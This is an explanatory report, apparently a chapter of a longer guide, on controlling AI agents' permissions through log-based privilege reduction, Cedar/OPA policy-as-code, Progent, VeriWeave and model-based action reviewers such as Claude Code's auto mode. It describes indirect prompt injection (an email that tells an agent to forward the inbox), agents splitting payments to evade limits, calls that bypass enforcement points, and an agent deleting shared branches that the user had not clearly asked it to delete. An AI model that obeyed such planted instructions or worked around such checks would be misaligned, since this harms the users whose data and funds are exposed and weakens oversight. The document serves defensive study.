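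The review program itself has broad access. Repokid needs permission to rewrite or delete the policies of every role in each AWS account it manages. An error in such a program, or an intruder who takes it over, could affect every agent at once, so the program belongs in the register too.

### How much a program can safely remove

Excess permissions are common in conventional software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines only when called, and found excess permissions in 47.7 per cent. Almost a fifth held unnecessary permissions that could help an intruder gain further rights. For AI agents, the available figures mostly measure opinion. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey sponsored by the identity vendor Aembit, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that agents often receive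 more access than they need.

Researchers have measured how far logs can help to reduce the excess. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe a program developed at AWS. It takes an existing policy P and a log of requests R, and looks for a new policy P′ such that

R ⊆ Granted(P′) ⊆ Granted(P),

where Granted(P) is the set of all requests that P allows. In other words, the new policy must allow everything in the log and nothing that the old policy refused. The old policy itself meets this condition, and so does a bare list of the logged requests, which would block the agent as soon as it opened a new file. The program avoids both extremes by considering only policies that keep the structure of the original, and choosing the strictest of these.

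In the paper's example, teaching assistants may perform any operation whose name begins with "Get" on any file in a course's storage. The log contains only downloads from the autumn term's folder, so the new policy allows only downloads from that folder. A teaching assistant can still open a file there that nobody has opened before.

The team tested the program on 11 AWS roles that colleagues had volunteered, with three months of logs for each. It removed 50 to 99 per cent of each role's permitted actions, and 76 per cent on average. To check whether the new policies would block legitimate work, the researchers derived policies from the beginning of each log and applied them to the whole log. For six roles, a policy based on the first 5 per cent of requests allowed every request. For another role, a policy based on the first 10 per cent allowed only 62 per cent of requests. Policies based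 on the first half of each log allowed every request for all the roles. This is encouraging for routine work, but three months of logs are too short to test for needs that arise once a year.

A second version of the program starts from a list of permissions that have gone unused for 180 days and writes a rule to deny them. For all six roles in this experiment, its first attempt would have blocked every request, because the only pattern it found that covered all the unused actions also matched every other action. After the researchers let it list actions separately, it cut the permitted actions by 57 per cent on average. A company can easily catch such errors by running each proposed policy against the existing log before enforcing it.

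The experiments above did not involve AI agents, but *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derived rules from the logs of two agent applications, a research assistant and an IT helpdesk. The system learns which tools an agent uses, in what order and with what kinds of input, and checks each call against these patterns. The researchers used 60 legitimate tasks per application for learning, and tested the rules on 40 more and on ten that violated the intended limits.

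The system caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the legitimate tasks. With only 20 violations, the true rate of missed violations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. The false-positive rate would be a problem for the accounts-payable agent. If the agent needed ten calls per invoice, it would handle 2,880 invoices a day, and the rules would stop 288 of them. However, half of the wrong rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the researchers argue that such tasks deserve attention anyway.

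Learned rules can also turn coincidences in the learning period into restrictions. One rule let an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its log. A rule learned from an invoice agent's activity in a quiet month might block the agent on the busiest night of the year.

Such results are difficult to compare because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. A test that counted only blocked attacks would give a perfect score to a program that removed every permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should also count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users.

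### Reviews after a change, drift detection and recommendations

Companies such as Okta, Saviynt, SailPoint and Microsoft sell identity-governance products, which track accounts and access rights across an organisation. Some of these products' automated checks do not depend on a usage window.

One option is to run a small review when something changes. If developers connect the accounts-payable agent to an outside text-recognition service, the program can prompt the owner to review that connection without reopening the whole list. Saviynt's *From Periodic Reviews to Continuous Trust* describes a procurement agent that starts with a narrow task and correct permissions, then connects to new tools and other agents within weeks. Saviynt presents continuous certification as the answer but doesn't measure its effect. It concedes that it hasn't resolved who decides what to do when an agent exceeds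 its bounds, or how to avoid sending people too many alerts.

In *drift detection*, a program compares the permissions in each system with those granted through the approved process. If an administrator grants a right directly in the finance application, with no matching request, the program reports or removes it. SC Media reports Okta's claim that its version can revoke such permissions in real time, but gives no measured results. The comparison can be fast because it needs no usage history. However, it checks only whether a permission was approved, so if the developers had obtained approval for the right to change bank details, drift detection would never report it, even if the agent didn't need it.

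Other products make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. With Google's recommender, an administrator accepts or dismisses each proposal. Knowing that the agent last used the permission "supplier master: modify" in October helps a reviewer who doesn't understand what the permission means. In *Non-Human Identity Governance*, an article from the vendor Oasis Security, Balboni (2026) adds that reviewers also need to know what would break if they removed the permission, and that they guess without such context.

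It is less certain whether recommendations improve decisions. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, preselecting "remove" increased removals without a significant gain in quality. But those defaults were the same for every permission, so they gave reviewers no information about any particular one. A recommendation based on each permission's use might do better, or reviewers might accept it as uncritically as they now approve whole lists.

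### Records that companies often lack

The loop can review only the agents it finds. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68 per cent reported high confidence in their visibility of agents. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, commissioned the survey and helped to write the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The problem is still plausible, because employees can create agents in ordinary office software without asking anyone. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* remarks that a system limited to the agents reported to it governs only "the compliant subset". In interviews for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), almost all practitioners thought that explaining what agents do first required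 an inventory with named owners.

Each agent also needs an owner who still works at the company and understands what it does. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents' accounts, separates technical owners from sponsors. According to Microsoft, sponsors answer for an agent's purpose and its access reviews, and every agent needs at least one. When a sponsor leaves, an automated workflow can transfer the sponsorship to that person's manager. The agent then still has a sponsor on record, but the manager may never have heard of it. The transfer should therefore trigger a small review, in which the new sponsor confirms the agent's purpose or retires it. Only 21 per cent of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

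Usage logs are of little value if they mix the agent's actions with someone else's. In Baron's survey, 43 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31 per cent let them work under a human user's identity (respondents could choose more than one answer). Only 32 per cent could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Suppose an agent sorts the finance director's email using the director's own login. Every time the director opens the payroll system, the log records the account using its payroll permission, so the review program keeps that permission even though the agent has never needed it. Shared accounts cause the same problem, because one agent's use of a permission preserves that permission for all the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Entra avoids this by logging actions under the agent's own identity.

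Finally, the program needs a connection to every application that holds permissions so it can read and remove them. A standard called SCIM lets one system create, change and delete accounts in others, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a draft extension for agents. Many applications still need a custom connection. Okta claims to have more than 8,000 existing connections and to have cut the time for building a new one from two or three months to as little as two days.

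A review program's connection to a system can be incomplete without anyone noticing. AWS's policy generator does not identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file, and Google's recommender does not take into account access lists that applications keep separately. A program that cannot see part of a system should report that part as unreviewed, because an empty list of excess permissions would otherwise appear to show that none exist.

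### When misuse looks like need

Even a complete log records only what an agent did, not what it should be allowed to do. Suppose that in May, before the company first runs the loop, the accounts-payable agent acts on a forged invoice and changes a supplier's bank details. On 1 June the log shows that the agent recently used its permission to change bank details, so a program that relies on usage alone will keep that permission. Each further fraudulent change will prevent its removal for another 90 days.

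Research on log-based policies largely assumes that the logs are free of malicious or misleading activity. D'Antoni and colleagues state in a footnote that their logs contain no malicious requests, which they consider reasonable because companies often run applications in a trial mode before opening them to users. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens while their system learns. Both assumptions are easier to defend for a closed test than for the log of an agent that has spent three months reading invoices from unknown senders.

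Commercial tools have similar weaknesses. When an account checks which permissions it has on a resource, Google's recommender counts every permission in the query as used. An agent that routinely checks its own rights could therefore make all of them look necessary. AWS's generator examines refused actions as well as successful ones, so an administrator has to make sure that a rightly blocked attempt doesn't become a permission in the new policy.

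The alternative is to derive permissions from the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could set new permissions for each task a person performed. An agent receives its task as text, so a program can work out the permissions before the agent starts. This needs no usage history, so past misuse cannot influence the result. But task descriptions can be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. The text that determines the permissions must therefore come from someone entitled to grant them, not from a document such as an invoice.

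The loop compares evidence of which permissions an agent uses with evidence of which it needs, and a mismatch is often informative. After the fraud in May, the agent has used its right to change bank details, but the register doesn't list that right as necessary for its job, so the program refers the permission to the owner and the security team. They may find that the agent's job has changed and the register is out of date, or they may find the forged invoice. By then the supplier's payment may already have gone, and only a check at the time of the action could have stopped it.

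If the agent instead pays a forged invoice that doesn't ask to change existing bank details, the two records agree. The agent's stated purpose includes scheduling payments, and it does this all day, so the loop will keep that permission regardless of how many payments go to a fraudster.

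## Access rules written as code

To limit which payments the accounts-payable agent makes, the company must check each one before the money leaves. In *policy-as-code*, people write the conditions for these checks in a machine-readable language, test them and keep them under version control, and a program applies them to every call.

The usual alternative is to write the access conditions into the application's own code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe three drawbacks of this in *Cedar*. Programmers can easily leave out a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, auditors must read the application's code to learn who can do what, and every new rule means changing the application. The paper presents Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS uses in its own products.

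### The path of one tool call

Suppose the agent wants to pay $3,200 for invoice 4471.

1. The agent calls the payment tool with the invoice number and the amount.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and puts together a request with four parts: the agent, the operation, the resource and the context, such as the amount and the time. It takes the agent's identity from the credential and the invoice's details from the finance system, because the agent's own account of either could be wrong.
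3. The decision point applies the rules to the request and returns "allow" or "deny".
4. The enforcement point passes the call to the finance system or blocks it.
5. The log records the request, the decision, the rules that produced it and the version of those rules.

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of the rules, is a convenient version number because any edit changes it. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) attaches one to every decision. An investigator can then evaluate an old request under the rules that applied at the time instead of today's.

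When *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) refuses an agent's tool call, it returns by default an error message with an explanation of the refusal and a request to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but it can also prompt the agent to look for a way around the rule.

### A policy for the accounts-payable agent

Two Cedar rules cover the agent's riskiest operations:

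```
// Rule 1: pay matched invoices, up to $10,000
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ap-agent",
  action == Action::"SchedulePayment",
  resource
)
when {
  resource is Invoice &&
  resource.matched &&
  context.amount <= 10000
};

// Rule 2: never change bank details
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"ap-agent",
  action == Action::"ChangeBankDetails",
  resource
);
```

In Cedar, the "principal" is whoever makes the request. The word "resource" on its own in the brackets matches any resource. The decision point checks each rule and stops at the first condition that fails.

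| Condition | Pay $3,200 for invoice 4471 | Change a supplier's account number |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: the principal is ap-agent | True | True |
| Rule 1: the operation is SchedulePayment | True | False |
| Rule 1: the resource is an invoice | True | Not evaluated |
| Rule 1: the invoice is matched | True | Not evaluated |
| Rule 1: the amount is at most $10,000 | True | Not evaluated |
| Rule 2: the principal is ap-agent | True | True |
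| Rule 2: the operation is ChangeBankDetails | False | True |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. If no rule permits an agent to make a $12,000 payment, the payment fails even if no rule forbids it. The agent also needs a "permit" rule to read an invoice.

Cedar denies by default, so rule 2 matters only when another rule would permit the change. This could happen if someone later writes a broader rule, such as one that lets all finance accounts edit supplier records. A "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, so the agent still couldn't change bank details. Rule 2 would also have blocked the use of the permission left over from testing, long before any review found it.

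A prohibition can fail in a less obvious way when its rule causes an error. Cedar ignores such rules when making a decision, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is safe for a "permit" rule, because the worst result is a wrong refusal. But suppose the company also forbids payments to blocked suppliers, and some supplier records imported from an old system have no "blocked" field. Reading the missing field causes an error, so Cedar ignores the prohibition and rule 1 allows the payment.

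Cedar includes a validator that can catch this before release. It needs a schema, which lists the types of records and their fields. If the schema marks "blocked" as optional, the validator rejects any rule that reads the field without first checking that it exists.

### Why a daily total needs stored state

Rule 1 limits each payment to $10,000 but does not limit the number of payments. At ten calls per invoice, the agent makes 2,880 payments daily, so it could send out $28.8 million a day without breaking the rule.

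The agent could also get around the limit by accident. If the decision point refuses a $12,000 payment and the error message suggests trying other arguments, the agent may try two payments of $6,000. Each is for a matched invoice and below the limit, so rule 1 allows both.

Cedar cannot prevent this on its own, because its policies cannot store anything between requests. Given the same request, data and rules, it always returns the same decision. Another component has to keep a running total and supply it with each request, so that a rule can include a condition such as

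`context.paidToday + context.amount <= 200000`

A second total, for each invoice, would stop the agent from splitting payments.

The component that keeps the totals then has to handle simultaneous calls. If the agent has paid $195,000 today and sends two payments of $4,000 at once, both checks may read $195,000 and allow the payments, bringing the day's total to $203,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. Agents that share a limit need the same protection.

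A payment that times out is harder to handle, because the bank may already have carried it out. The company should keep the amount reserved until the bank confirms what happened. Conventional programs avoid paying twice by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, so the bank can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching to another tool, and the new attempt then lacks the original identifier.

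### From a draft rule to an enforced one

A developer writing a payment limit in Cedar needs to learn from the head of accounts payable what the limit should be. The easiest way for them to agree on the rule is to write example requests with the expected decision for each. A payment of exactly $10,000 should succeed, one of $10,001 should fail, and so should any payment for an unmatched invoice. The developer turns these examples into automated tests, which run whenever anyone edits the rules. A second person approves the change, and who that is depends on how the company assigns responsibility.

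Next, the developer can run the new rules on past requests. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend comparing decisions as well as the text of the rules, so that reviewers see which requests the change would newly allow or deny. If the company wants to lower the limit to $5,000, it might find that the new rule would have refused 4,100 of the last quarter's 259,200 payments, nearly all of them for rent and electricity. It could then write an exception for those suppliers before the lower limit takes effect.

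This replay works only if the log contains the data behind each decision. An invoice that had no match in March may have one by June, so today's records could produce a different result. Like the 90-day usage check, a replay can miss rare needs such as the year-end accruals.

The new rules can then go live in stages. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose four: logging the agent's actions, computing decisions without enforcing them, enforcing rules for well-understood actions, and extending enforcement to the rest. They do not test this sequence, but the second stage, which they call shadow mode, is an easy way to find mistakes. However, a forged invoice still gets paid during the trial. A company that never wants its agent to change bank details would learn little from a long trial of rule 2 and can enforce it almost immediately.

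If a release goes wrong, the company can return to the previous version within minutes, provided it has kept that version ready to deploy. A rollback changes future decisions but doesn't recover money already sent. It also removes any protection the new version added. When a new rule blocks too much, adding a narrow exception may therefore be safer than withdrawing the whole release.

### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

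Open Policy Agent (OPA) is the main open-source alternative to Cedar. It is a general-purpose decision point that uses rules written in Rego. Rego builds on Datalog, a logic programming language, and can express more than Cedar. For example, rule writers can choose how to combine conflicting rules.

Rego's flexibility also makes mistakes easier. Rego has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny", so the policy author has to write the logic that lets a prohibition override a permission. If one permissive rule omits that logic, it may approve a forbidden request. Rego evaluation can also be very slow in the worst case, and no general procedure can determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

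The Cedar policy language deliberately omits features that would make it impossible to determine whether two versions of a policy always give the same decision. A program translates Cedar rules into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, software that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If it finds one, the developer gets that request as an example. If none exists, the two versions give the same decision on every possible request.

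Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this with a to-do list application. One rewritten rule was meant to stop interns from creating lists, but it also stopped them from seeing lists they already owned, and the solver produced an example of a request blocked in this way. Across the paper's examples, the translation and search took 75 milliseconds on average.

The invented company could use the same method to prove that its rules never allow the agent to change bank details. Unlike a replay of past logs, the proof would cover requests that nobody has made yet. The replay shows how many real payments a rule change would affect. Neither method can detect that an invoice's "matched" field is wrong, because both use the data as recorded.

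A proof also depends on the schema. In another of the paper's examples, developers merge two rules into one without changing any decision, but the two versions stop being equivalent when someone adds a new operation to a group named in the merged rule. The company should therefore repeat its proofs whenever the list of operations changes, even if nobody has edited the rules.

Cutler and colleagues also proved properties of the language itself, including that an applicable "forbid" rule always leads to a denial. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of Cedar. To check that the real software behaves like the model, the team runs both on random inputs. This testing has found nearly two dozen bugs.

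The paper reports that Cedar is much faster than Rego. In a document-sharing example with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. Across three example applications, Cedar was between 43 and 81 times faster on average. Most of the paper's authors worked at AWS. The examples also depended on nested groups, which Cedar handles directly but Rego must compute from the data. Rego scales much better if the application does that computation in advance.

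The difference hardly matters for the accounts-payable agent, whose 28,800 daily decisions would take less than 20 seconds even at 676 microseconds each. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues got the opposite order, with 1.89 milliseconds for OPA and 8.56 for Cedar, but their times include more than the decision itself, and they warn that the two were deployed differently. A company with a few agents can choose between the languages according to what its staff can read and what it wants to prove. AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, which checks tool calls at a gateway between an agent and its tools.

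### Writing a policy for each task

A fixed policy suits the accounts-payable agent because the agent does the same work all day. A personal assistant might summarise email in one task and book flights in the next, and a policy broad enough for both would allow more than either task needs. In Progent, a language model writes a new policy for each task, based on the user's request, and may revise it as the agent learns more.

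Shi and colleagues illustrate the risk of such revisions with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy lets the agent only search for that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary on the messaging service Slack, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting messages. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker plants in data the agent will read. If the model follows this instruction, it will also propose adding the tool for sending email.

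Progent uses an SMT solver to check every proposed revision. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing that the current one refuses, the same limit that D'Antoni and colleagues set for policies derived from logs. Any other revision goes to a separate approval step, which can be a person or an automatic setting. Allowing either the Slack tool or the email tool would expand access and so need approval. Both proposals originate in an email, and the solver cannot determine which one serves the user.

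Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 per cent with no defence to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

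These results are stronger than they may appear because Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the protection came from the policies that the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5 per cent.

No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never let the agent send money to arbitrary recipients. The access reviews at the telecommunications provider suggest that real reviewers would miss more.

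A personal assistant would produce few approval requests, since only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval. If the accounts-payable agent used Progent and revised its policy once per invoice, the same rate would produce about 173 requests a day.

### Asking for evidence, with a third possible answer

VeriWeave Govern, from researchers at the universities of Klagenfurt and Kinshasa, adds a third decision, "review", which sends the action to a person. A rule can also require a specific type of evidence. For example, the invented company could require a signed delivery note for every payment above $10,000. If the note were missing or out of date, VeriWeave would send the payment for review, however many other documents were supplied. Actions that no rule covers also go to review, whereas Cedar would deny them. If several rules apply, "deny" overrides "review", which overrides "allow".

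The researchers first tested the system on GovernBench, a set of 60,000 synthetic cases that includes forged signatures, outdated documents and unknown actions. VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9 per cent of cases and never allowed an action it shouldn't have. Simpler systems that consider only roles or only attributes were right in 58.6 and 49.5 per cent of cases, respectively.

This comparison is weak evidence of how well the system would work in a company, because the benchmark's correct answers follow the same principles of evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces. Switching off one component at a time gave more useful results. Without the evidence requirement, the system wrongly allowed 28.7 per cent of all cases, and without the rule that "deny" comes first, 21.2 per cent. Removing the check for contradictory evidence made almost no difference (0.08 per cent).

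For a second test, the researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged the actions independently and agreed on every one, with 80 to be allowed, 20 reviewed and 50 denied. VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar, each running an equivalent set of rules, matched those judgements 80 per cent of the time. None allowed any of the 70 actions that should have been reviewed or denied, but with a sample that small, the true false-negative rate could be as high as 5 per cent. Each sent 30 acceptable actions to review, a false-positive rate of 37.5 per cent.

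The identical scores suggest that the mistakes came from the rules rather than the software that applied them. The researchers' own provisional answers had been too cautious in the same number of cases. Clearer rules could reduce unnecessary reviews without weakening any prohibition, but someone has to notice the pattern and rewrite the rules.

Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with the human judges in 97.3 per cent of the 150 scenarios and made no false allows. It was not tested on the GovernBench cases with forged or outdated evidence, so the result does not show how it would handle deliberate deception. It averaged 1.34 seconds per decision.

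In a load test, VeriWeave handled 40,040 requests without a failure, peaking at about 414 per second. That peak rate would be enough for about 1,200 agents working at the pace of the accounts-payable agent.

### What the decision point can observe

A rule can test only the information that reaches the decision point. Rule 1 requires a matched invoice, but the accounts-payable agent does the matching. If a forged invoice tricks the agent into recording a match, the rule will allow the payment, and the log will show a correct decision even though the agent's record was false.

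The company can fix this by having a separate program check the invoice's supplier, order number and amount against its orders, and by preventing the agent from writing to the "matched" field. A forged invoice without a corresponding order would fail this check. A forged copy of a genuine invoice might still pass, so another rule should require the payment to go to the account number on file. The rules can confirm that the goods arrived only if the warehouse records deliveries in a system that the decision point can read.

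Some attacks break no access rules. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text leads an AI travel agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. The booking uses a permitted tool and a valid type of argument, and it fits the user's task, so a rule on tool calls would not block it. Only a human or model reviewer can judge whether a permitted action is also sensible.

### Restrictions lost in translation

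A rule that captures exactly what someone approved may still lose part of its meaning before it reaches the system that carries out the action. In an example by Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient. But the credential the system then issues to the agent carries only a general permission to send mail. When the agent tries to send something to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the message.

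Every component has followed its own rules, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. Zhou and Zhang state a condition for the system as a whole. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that these controls allow, and α (alpha) translates those effects into the terms of the policy. If ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, then the implementation preserves the restrictions when

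α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

In the example, the controls allow a message to Bob. This translates to "send to Bob", which the policy does not permit, so the condition fails. The condition only requires that the policy permit whatever the controls allow, so a mail service that blocked some messages to Alice would satisfy it, although the user would lose useful work.

The accounts-payable agent could have the same problem if its credential for the bank allowed payments without a size limit. Only the enforcement point would then apply the $10,000 limit, and the bank would accept a payment of any size that reached it by another route. A limit set by the bank on the account would prevent this.

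A program can verify the condition automatically if the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects use a sufficiently simple logic, the translation α omits no possible effect, and the agent has no unmonitored way to act. The second requirement will be the hardest for most companies to meet, because it depends on accurate descriptions of tools that other firms may run.

### Tools that change behind the same name

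A rule refers to a tool by name, but the tool's developers can change what it does. Zhou and Zhang mention a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The existing rules still apply, but none covers the new disclosure.

A small convenience feature could defeat rule 2. Suppose the finance software's developers update SchedulePayment so that, if an invoice shows a new account number, the software saves it to the supplier's record before paying. The agent never requests ChangeBankDetails, so rule 2 never applies. Rule 1 allows the call because the invoice is matched and below the limit.

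Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, explicit descriptions of the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. The decision point could then compare the tool's effects with the policy instead of relying on the tool's name. A contract that lists effects the tool cannot produce causes unnecessary refusals, and one that omits an effect leaves that effect unchecked. Someone also has to update the contract with every release.

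If a tool runs on another firm's servers, the company may not learn about a release. The company can still run the tool in an isolated test environment, record its network connections and the changes it makes, and compare both with the previous version's. This would reveal the new account number in the supplier's record if a test invoice contained one.

### Calls that bypass the enforcement point

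An enforcement point can check only the calls that pass through it. A user can install Progent as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent product never reach the proxy. To cover those tools too, developers have to add Progent to the agent's code, which takes a few lines.

The accounts-payable agent might also be able to run short programs, for instance to read unusual file formats. If the agent's credential gives direct access to the finance database, such a program can change an account number without calling any tool. The decision point never receives a request, so its log looks normal.

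Some systems therefore put their checks closer to the resource. Zhou and Zhang describe one that intercepts a browser agent's web requests and another that confines the processes in which tools run. The invented company could achieve much the same by keeping the credential at the enforcement point, out of the agent's reach, and having the finance system refuse any connection from the agent's machine that bypasses that point. An administrator can check for routes the rules don't cover by trying to reach the database from that machine.

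### Checking rules that a model has drafted

Language models make rules much easier to write, but the quality of the drafts varies. When Shi and colleagues compared several models as policy writers for Progent, attackers succeeded in up to 5 per cent of AgentDojo cases with some models and in 1 per cent with the best. Most of the remaining failures on ASB occurred because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

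Progent's solver checks a revision by comparing it with the earlier policy, so it cannot check the first draft this way. Shi and colleagues let an organisation add fixed, human-written rules that override the model's. If a fixed rule forbids the agent to change bank details, no draft can permit it. A company that uses Cedar can also use a solver to prove that a draft never allows certain requests, and run the draft against its existing tests.

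Someone other than the model should write those tests. If the head of accounts payable asks for a rule that lets the agent "pay matched invoices up to $10,000", the limit could apply to each payment, each invoice or each day. If the same model writes both the rule and the tests, it will probably use the same interpretation in both, and every test will pass even if that interpretation is wrong. The solver can't catch the error either, because it only compares one written rule with another. The developer has to ask the head of accounts payable which limit was meant.

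## Human and model reviewers of single actions

A written rule needs a condition that someone can state in advance. Some actions have no such condition, because whether they are acceptable depends on what a person meant. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up my branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies may exist both on the programmer's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The request covers old branches on the programmer's computer but might not cover the copies on the server, and deleting those could destroy a colleague's work.

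Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a similar example, adapted from the company's log of incidents. A programmer asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a group by name and tried to delete them. A rule against all deletions on the server would have stopped this, but it would also stop the agent when a programmer does want the shared copies there deleted. A rule could check who created each branch, but not whether the programmer meant the branches on the server.

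The text of a command may also reveal little about its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another because of that project's build instructions.

The accounts-payable agent has the same problem when its manager writes "settle everything we owe Brandt Paper by Friday". Three of Brandt's invoices are in dispute, but the Cedar rule allows the agent to pay them because they are matched and under $10,000. A person or a *model-based reviewer* has to compare the payment with the request. A model-based reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a person.

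### Approval fatigue

The obvious reviewer is the person who gave the agent its task. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files, which could mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*, although a high approval rate does not prove carelessness here any more than it does for managers who certify permissions.

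Some users also turn the prompts off. In June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule lets an agent do almost anything on a computer, because a Python program can.

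To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was false, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, Claude Code's model-based reviewer, on the same commands.

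The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The published totals imply the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

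Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue. If the accounts-payable agent asked permission for every call, its reviewer would reach the fiftieth prompt in two and a half minutes.

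Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about doubtful cases such as the shared branches. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the study. A developer guarding her own production database might do much better than 13.6 per cent, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

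Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The flagged sessions were not a random sample, and users chose the mode themselves, so some may have preferred manual approval for the work they considered riskiest.

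### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent explores a project and writes down what it intends to do, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves.

Programmers may reject a plan because they dislike the design or want another step, even if the plan is safe, and rejecting it is also how they ask for changes. The tester study planted dangerous commands, not dangerous plans, so it cannot show how many dangerous plans people would catch. But the 39 per cent shows that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them. This is plausible, because a plan describes the work in terms the user understands and arrives once per task instead of every few seconds.

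The accounts-payable agent makes 28,800 calls a day, and reviewing each one for five seconds would take 40 hours. The head of accounts payable could instead review one payment plan each morning, listing the total for each supplier, any disputed invoices and any account numbers that had changed since the last payment. The three disputed Brandt invoices would then appear together before any money moved.

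Approving a plan does not settle every later action. The plan may not specify the exact content of each call, and the agent may open a forged invoice an hour after the manager has approved the day's payments. Claude Code therefore includes an option to approve a plan and start auto mode, which reviews individual actions as the agent carries out the plan.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's description of the original design can be broken down into five steps:

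1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Some harmless tools are always allowed, and users can add rules of their own. Very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands, have no effect while auto mode is on.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory go ahead without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
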